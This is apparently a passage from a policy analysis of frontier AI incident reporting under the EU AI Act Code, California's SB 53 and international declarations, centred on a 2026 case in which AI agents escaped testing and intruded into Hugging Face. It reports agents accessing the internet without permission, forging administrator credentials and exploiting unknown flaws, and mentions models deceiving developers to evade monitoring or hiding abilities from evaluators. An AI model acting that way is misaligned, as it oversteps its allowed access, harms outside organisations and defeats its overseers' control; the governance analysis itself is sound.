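The Code also requires much more information than California does. A company's first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can send its analysis of the causes later. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final version within 60 days after that. California requires only four things, according to the text on CounselStack, a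 legal database: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

The OECD's criteria help governments describe incidents in the same way, but don't require anyone to report them. The voluntary commitments are even looser, although the Paris Call of November 2026 adds a promise to share alerts.

### The Hugging Face incident under each instrument

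Under the Code, the Hugging Face intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The dates for both companies would be:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company identified its model's role | 20 July | 24 July |
| Code deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 29 July |
| SB 53 deadline, if the incident qualified | 4 August | 8 August |
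| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

A Commission official said on 31 July that both providers had informed the Commission before going public, according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, OpenAI contacted the Commission in time. Anthropic may have too, but a message sent on the morning of 30 July would have been a day late. It is also unclear whether either company sent everything a first report must contain.

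A lawyer could argue that the five-day rule did not apply, but a company that relied on this argument would be taking a risk. The Code gives priority to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not list cybersecurity breaches. However, under this reading the Code's five-day deadline would apply to very few incidents.

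Under SB 53, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, and neither company has described damage anywhere near the $1 billion that California counts as catastrophic. The remaining ground for reporting is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials, which California could treat as deception, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were attacking software rather than misleading the company. Anthropic has a stronger case for not reporting, because it found that its models had not deliberately tried to escape.

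California might still have learned of the incident from a summary of the developer's risk assessments. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send these summaries, which cover catastrophic risk from internal use, to the state every three months by default. Summaries this infrequent are a poor substitute for an alert, though.

A government using the OECD's criteria could have recorded the intrusion in a form other governments would recognise, but OpenAI had no duty to supply the information. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct asks developers to share information about incidents, which OpenAI did when it published its findings.

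Both mandatory deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it had nothing to report until it looked for incidents in July. OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Since no outside organisation had yet suffered harm, the May activity was probably what the Code calls a near miss. Companies include near misses in a report on a serious incident but do not have to report them alone.

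The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in media reports and incident databases, but California's deadline gives a company little reason to search its logs.

### Whether the criteria catch real incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the rules as they stood in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident. They started with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI rules and from fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied details of each to see when the result would change.

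Five incidents warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, and less well for harm that builds up over time. For example, users of xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, but each image might count as only moderately severe. The researchers escalated the case after grouping the images together. However, they report that neither this case nor one about psychological harm from chatbots reached the "severe" level in any single category, so two of the five escalations depended heavily on judgement.

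The study tested the researchers' own criteria, so its numbers do not show how many incidents the AI Act or SB 53 would miss. The researchers base their criticism of those laws on reading the texts. They object that the laws mostly require confirmed harm, assess each incident separately, use some thresholds that nobody can measure, and are written for distinct events, although some harms are continuous. A cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below California's thresholds.

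The point about confirmed harm is stronger than the paper suggests. For SB 53, the paper cites the definition that protects whistleblowers, under which the theft of model weights can qualify if it damages property, but the definition for incident reports requires death or bodily injury.

The researchers' own criteria include an immediate trigger for loss of developer control, with no need to prove harm. The Hugging Face incident would probably have met it. They also point to EU financial rules, under which an incident can count as major if it affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours. A company can check figures like these within days, which is harder to do with a phrase such as "serious harm".

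### What the AI Office has done

The duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The office can now demand documents and access to models, and seek fines. The unit responsible had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, as Mätzler notes, so it does not depend entirely on what developers choose to report.

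The Commission began with informal talks. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that officials were discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and included additional questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

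By October, the AI Office was asking about the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. A complete first report under Commitment 9, with its updates, should have provided much of this information.

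The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that the Commission could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

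### Whether the research exemption applies

An investigation would have to address the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

Some lawyers think the exemption applies, and theirs is the more natural reading of the text. Both companies were testing models, and neither meant to test them on outsiders. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, which suggests a planned trial rather than an accident. If any unexpected effect could cancel the exemption, developers would not know in advance whether the law covered an experiment.

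But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. There is a good argument for this if the model is already on the market, because its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code's reporting duty covers "the entire model lifecycle". It would be odd if a provider could avoid the duty by calling a later use of the same model a test.

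The answer may therefore depend on which model caused the harm. The exemption is most likely to cover OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. It is less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market, but Sol played a smaller part. The three Anthropic incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic has not given the date of each run, so outsiders cannot tell whether the first two models were on the market at the time.

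This is a poor way to decide who must report. Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion whichever model was responsible, and other companies would have needed the same warning. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers escaped models. If the Act does not, legislators could leave ordinary research exempt and still require a report once a test affects someone else's systems. SB 53 already covers models that a developer uses only internally, though few incidents meet its definition.

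### A common template

The simplest remedy is for companies to send every authority the same form. The template that the Commission published on 4 November 2025 for incidents involving models with systemic risk is a suitable starting point. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. To use it in California, a company would need to add only why the incident qualifies under SB 53 and whether it involved internal use.

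The OECD's criteria could provide shared terms for the fields. The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidance that it seeks to align incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible". But the guidance covers reports on high-risk AI systems, not on general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the Commission is aligning the less urgent form first.

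A template would save some work and make incidents easier to compare, but it would not settle whether a company has to report or by what deadline, which were the harder questions in July.

### Accepting a report made elsewhere

An authority could go further and treat a report to another authority as sufficient. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal rules then fulfills California's reporting duty by following them. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53.

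This design is sensible because it removes a duplicate report but keeps the penalty. But the federal rules do not have to require a report to California, so the state might not learn of incidents unless the federal government passes them on. California can also designate only federal rules, so a report to the AI Office cannot replace one to California. Commitment 9 has no matching provision for reports made outside the EU.

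Extending the idea to California would be difficult while its definitions differ from the EU's. A company that reported a breach to California on day 15 would have missed the AI Office's deadline by ten days. California could more easily accept a European report, which comes sooner and contains more. But if a model deceived its developer without causing harm, the incident might be reportable in California and not in the EU, so California would still need its own rule for such cases.

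### Sharing between authorities

Authorities could also keep their own rules and share what they learn. This would have helped most in July, when the AI Office may have been entitled to a report that California was not. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

California law allows the state to share incident reports with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list that Davis Wright Tremaine gives does not include foreign authorities. The federal government could pass reports on to them if it agreed to do so. A company could also consent to sharing when it files, or send the same alert to several authorities itself.

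Companies have good reason to want incident reports kept confidential. A report may describe an unpatched software flaw, name a victim that wants to stay anonymous, or reveal how a company trains its models. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a company that expects a leak may include less detail.

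Existing rules partly address this objection. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and keep the information secure, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Commission also accepts that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. These protections do not automatically apply when a document is sent abroad. A report exempt from disclosure in California could be open to a records request in another country, so authorities would need to agree on equal protection before exchanging anything.

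The authorities would not need to exchange full reports, though. A first alert could give the dates, the type of incident, the model, the countries affected and whether the company has contained the incident. The authority that received the full report could withhold the technical details until the software's maintainers had fixed the flaws, and could withhold the victim's name unless the victim agreed to release it. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role within a day of discovering it and published its full technical report five weeks later, so an early alert need not wait for the sensitive details.

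## The case for common rules and the case against

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of leaders called for countries to oversee the most advanced AI models together. Finland and Norway led the first group, which published its declaration on 21 September. The second met on 9 November at French President Macron's invitation and signed the Paris Call. Both wanted common standards, but neither worked out which rules need to be the same everywhere. The case for common rules is much stronger for some subjects than others.

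### What the two declarations promise

Leaders from 20 countries and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) when it was published. The call stayed open for endorsement, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

Sources also differ on who signed the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which reproduces the full text, lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counts six governments and ten companies. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both declarations, while the United States and China signed neither.

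| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Governments and the Commission's president | Governments and companies, but not the Commission |
| Testing | Companies should adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Thresholds | UN members should explore an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds | None |
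| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents | Signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing information about them |
| The EU Code or the OECD | Names neither | Names neither, but cites the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments |

The September call is firmer on testing, but the leaders addressed this demand to companies, none of which signed. The leaders did not promise to require testing by law. They also did not say what the capability thresholds should be or who should set them.

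Nine companies have signed the Paris Call, but its wording on outside testing leaves them about as much discretion as the Seoul commitments did. At least six of the nine have also signed the EU Code, which already requires independent evaluators, with some exceptions, so the new promise adds little for them in Europe. Google signed the Code but not the Paris Call, so not signing the Call is not good evidence that a company rejects outside scrutiny.

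In one stricter commitment, signatories of the Paris Call promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Governments and companies that sign it can take on different duties, because these standards vary by country. A company mostly promises to obey rules it already has to follow if its country has demanding standards, and promises very little if its country has none.

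The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a common framework for evaluating and managing risk. The framework should build on "existing frameworks", but the text does not name them, so a company that has organised its testing around the EU Code can't tell whether it would have to change anything. In the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results", but neither declaration includes a deadline.

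### Canada's proposed board

Canada wants a permanent organisation. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that a global body for "technology stability", like the Financial Stability Board, would make sense. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), his AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed a Technology Stability Board with other G7 governments. Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before release.

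A board that tested AI models would go further than the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The Financial Stability Board recommends common policies and reviews whether its members follow them, but it can't legally bind them and doesn't inspect banks itself. To test models, an AI board would need its own evaluators, secure computers and access to unreleased models. Companies would decide whether to grant that access unless governments passed laws requiring it.

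It is also unclear what would happen if a model did badly. Governments would have to give up some control for a board to have the power to block a release, while a board that only published findings would leave the decision to each government. If national authorities did not accept those findings, companies would have one more test to support.

The board does not exist yet. Karadeglija reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026) that on 3 December Solomon was still arguing for governments to set something up very quickly. Uuk notes that the civil society letter calling for full enforcement of the Code also asked EU leaders to back the board. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader appeal for a multilateral framework by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent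 oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### The US government's objection

In a speech at the UN the day after Finland and Norway published their call, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Several of the leading developers are American, so an international body without US support would depend on those companies' goodwill or on other countries' power to restrict sales.

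The administration has not always opposed all international rules. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for an international regime that "fosters AI technology rather than strangles it". Although the United States did not sign the Paris Call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions on 9 November. But Prović and Lisa Soder pointed out in 2025 that the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an explicit mission to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

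The administration's alternative is an accord that technology executives signed with Trump in September. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been working on a self-regulatory standards body. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed copying the authority that oversees US brokers. That authority answers to a federal regulator and can expel its members, so an AI body without such powers would be much weaker.

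The EU hopes that US policy will change. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen saw a chance, though not a quick one, to raise global rules with American legislators after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Governments that want common rules soon will probably have to start without the United States.

### The case for common rules

The usual complaint about fragmentation is that it makes companies repeat the same work. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with several sets of frontier AI rules at once. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) collects the best-known complaints from industry. Google's Kent Walker said the Code risked slowing down AI in Europe, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said it would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models there.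 The heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the rules. None of these complaints, as Chatham House reports them, includes a figure. They are also mainly about how strict EU rules are, and a single global rule that was equally strict could cost companies just as much.

Duplicate evaluations could take longer than the gap between model releases. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. If the AI Office, Canada's board and a US agency each required a separate one, and a company ran them one after another, they would take about 12 weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 10 or 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Running the evaluations at the same time would shorten the delay, but the company would still need staff and computing power for all three.

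The evidence is better that the same facts can count differently under different rules. The AI Security Institute's test of OpenAI's models suited a capability threshold but could not show whether the models were safe to release. The gaps between laws are also well documented. Some models fall between the EU's compute threshold and California's, and OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face appears to have been reportable to the AI Office but perhaps not to California.

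Critics of fragmentation also worry that companies will choose the laxest rules. The AI Act makes this harder for products because it applies to any company that places a covered model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. A company can escape only by staying out of the market or delaying its release there. Soder and Prović mention that providers have threatened to delay European releases, which is weaker evidence than a documented case of a company doing so to avoid the rules. Chatham House is more hopeful because many companies complained about the Code and then signed it.

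A company can more easily choose lax rules before its model goes on sale, because it can decide where to train and test the model. The Code also does not cover models that a company uses only for its own research. The July incidents happened during testing, so common rules on internal testing would close a gap that rules on market access can't.

The best argument for common limits is that harm from AI can cross borders, which is true whatever companies' costs or motives are. CeSIA (2025), the French AI safety centre, argued when it helped launch the campaign for red lines that fragmented national efforts can't manage a borderless technology. CeSIA's claim is an assertion rather than evidence, but the reasoning is sound for some risks. Suppose nine countries ban a model because it would help attackers too much, and a tenth allows it. Attackers who get the model from the tenth country can still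 use it against hospitals in the other nine. The nine would have given up the model's benefits and got only part of the protection.

### The case for some differences

Soder and Prović describe frontier AI rules as having "convergent goals, divergent methods" and argue that this could be a strength, because governments can try different approaches and learn which ones work. The AI Office, for example, will collect frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports that could show which risk assessments predict real problems. Soder and Prović state that the opinions in their brief are their own, but it is not a fully independent assessment of the Code, because Prović works at the AI Office and the European Commission may review what its staff publish.

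Learning from differences between rules is harder here than in many other areas of policy because the leading developers follow several sets of rules at once. If OpenAI has fewer incidents next year, nobody will be able to tell whether European law, Californian law or its own framework was responsible. Comparing testing methods is more promising. If two institutes test the same model in different ways and only one foresees a problem that later occurs, others should take note of its method.

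Somebody also has to publish the results, because other governments may see only summaries of what companies send the AI Office. If the AI Office doesn't share what it learns, other countries face the drawbacks of different rules and get little of the benefit. Chatham House suggests that the office publish a report on how the Code was developed, including what went wrong, and share its findings with the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes. This would help other governments draft their own codes, but they would learn more from evidence on how well the measures work in practice.

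Using different methods also protects against a shared mistake, a danger close to the groupthink that the OECD's panel warned about. Suppose that any one testing method has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If three authorities use the same method in the same way, there is a 20% chance that all three miss it. If they use three independent methods, that chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

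Using three methods also increases the risk of false alarms. If each method has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, the chance of at least one rises from 5% to about 14%. Real methods are also not fully independent. Evaluators may rely on the same information from the company, and a model that hides its abilities could mislead all of them. The true chance that all three methods miss the same problem would be somewhere between 0.8% and 20%, and running three separate tests is worthwhile only if it is much closer to 0.8%.

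The third argument for differences is that the parties may agree only on the weakest terms. CeSIA criticised the Paris Call for lacking teeth, according to Stanciuc, who also points out that the Call sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA campaigns for international red lines, so it was likely to find a text without them inadequate, but it is right that they are missing. The governments in September asked for "mandatory" testing. Seven weeks later, with companies among the signatories, the wording was "where appropriate". Companies may have weakened the text, but it is also easier to make firm demands of others than to accept them, and the two groups of governments were different.

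A weak agreement does most harm when it stops governments from going further. The EU could keep a stricter Code if an international text set a minimum, but if the text set a maximum, the EU would have to drop whatever the others rejected. Nothing in the Paris Call prevents stricter national rules. However, a company could still cite its wording as the international norm when arguing for a weaker Code, and Article 56 does encourage codes that take international approaches into account.

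### Which differences matter

Neither side is right about every kind of rule. Authorities learn almost nothing from trying different report formats, such as putting the date in the first field rather than the third, and different categories make incidents harder to compare. The Paris Call is most useful here because its signatories support a standard format for evaluation results and common classes of incident.

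Definitions need more care, since some of them contain political choices. Authorities could easily agree on what counts as a successful run in a cyber test. Agreeing on the meaning of "systemic risk" would involve such a choice, because the EU includes large-scale manipulation and California's law mostly leaves it out. If the EU adopted California's definition for the sake of consistency, companies would no longer have to look for that risk. A better solution is to use the same wording where the definitions overlap and to label the rest clearly as specific to the EU.

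Both sides have a good case on evaluation methods. Authorities could agree on how to run and report tests while still using different tests, a compromise that suits cyber tests and should work more widely. Results would then be easier to reuse without exposing every country to the same blind spot.

Acceptable risk is the hardest subject, and how far governments need to agree on it should depend on the type of harm. A country can regulate how a chatbot tries to persuade its own voters, and can reasonably be stricter than its neighbours. It has much less control over an attack that someone abroad carries out using a model banned at home. For biological weapons and major cyberattacks, different limits leave cautious countries exposed to risks that others choose to accept, so a common limit would be worth a good deal of compromise.

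Neither declaration contains such a limit. The September call comes closer, because an institution that convened states when a model crossed a capability threshold would at least make them discuss the same model at the same time. But governments that disagree about how much risk to accept could still make different decisions.

### Accepting another country's assessment

Mutual recognition lets authorities keep their own rules and share some of the work. One authority accepts an assessment by another, or by a body the other has approved, instead of repeating it. Since 2019, the EU and the United States have been able to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories for many medicines, after each checked that the other's inspectors work to an equivalent standard. Each still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

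For AI models, the equivalent would be to accept another authority's finding about what a model can do but not its conclusion that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office could accept a British finding that a model can break into a certain kind of network and compare it with the company's tiers under the Code. This would work even if the UK had no legal limit.

The AI Act already allows something similar for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 39, assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU can be authorised to do the same work as European ones. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, but the Code lets signatories use evaluators from outside Europe. The AI Office could therefore start without a treaty, by accepting individual test results as evidence.

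Recognition would need several conditions to work:

- Both authorities must know that they are looking at the same model. A company may change a model or its safeguards between a test and the release, so the evaluator has to record the exact version and settings.
- The evaluator must be competent, independent and able to get enough access. Soder and Prović note that the UK institute works as a technical partner to companies and lacks enforcement powers. If a company refused some of the access the institute wanted, the AI Office would need to know.
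- The receiving authority must see enough evidence to check the finding. A one-page certificate would not have revealed that a configuration error gave OpenAI's models extra access in the Zero Energy test, but the institute's full account did.
- Authorities must protect confidential material to an equal standard, or companies and evaluators will remove the most useful details.
- Either side must be able to repeat a test, reject a finding and suspend recognition if the other's work gets worse.

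The US government could find this easier to accept than an international regulator, since national authorities would still make every decision about a release. But there has to be an assessment to recognise, and a company's account of its own conduct under Trump's accord would not be enough, because the company would have chosen what to examine.

Mutual recognition could also bring back the problem of companies choosing the laxest rules. In the earlier example, three independent tests had only a 0.8% chance of all missing a dangerous capability, which protects against missed dangers if authorities act on any warning. If a company could instead submit only its most favourable result, it would need just one test to miss the capability, and the chance of at least one miss is about 49%. Authorities that recognise one another's assessments should therefore require companies to disclose every test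 of the model and its result.
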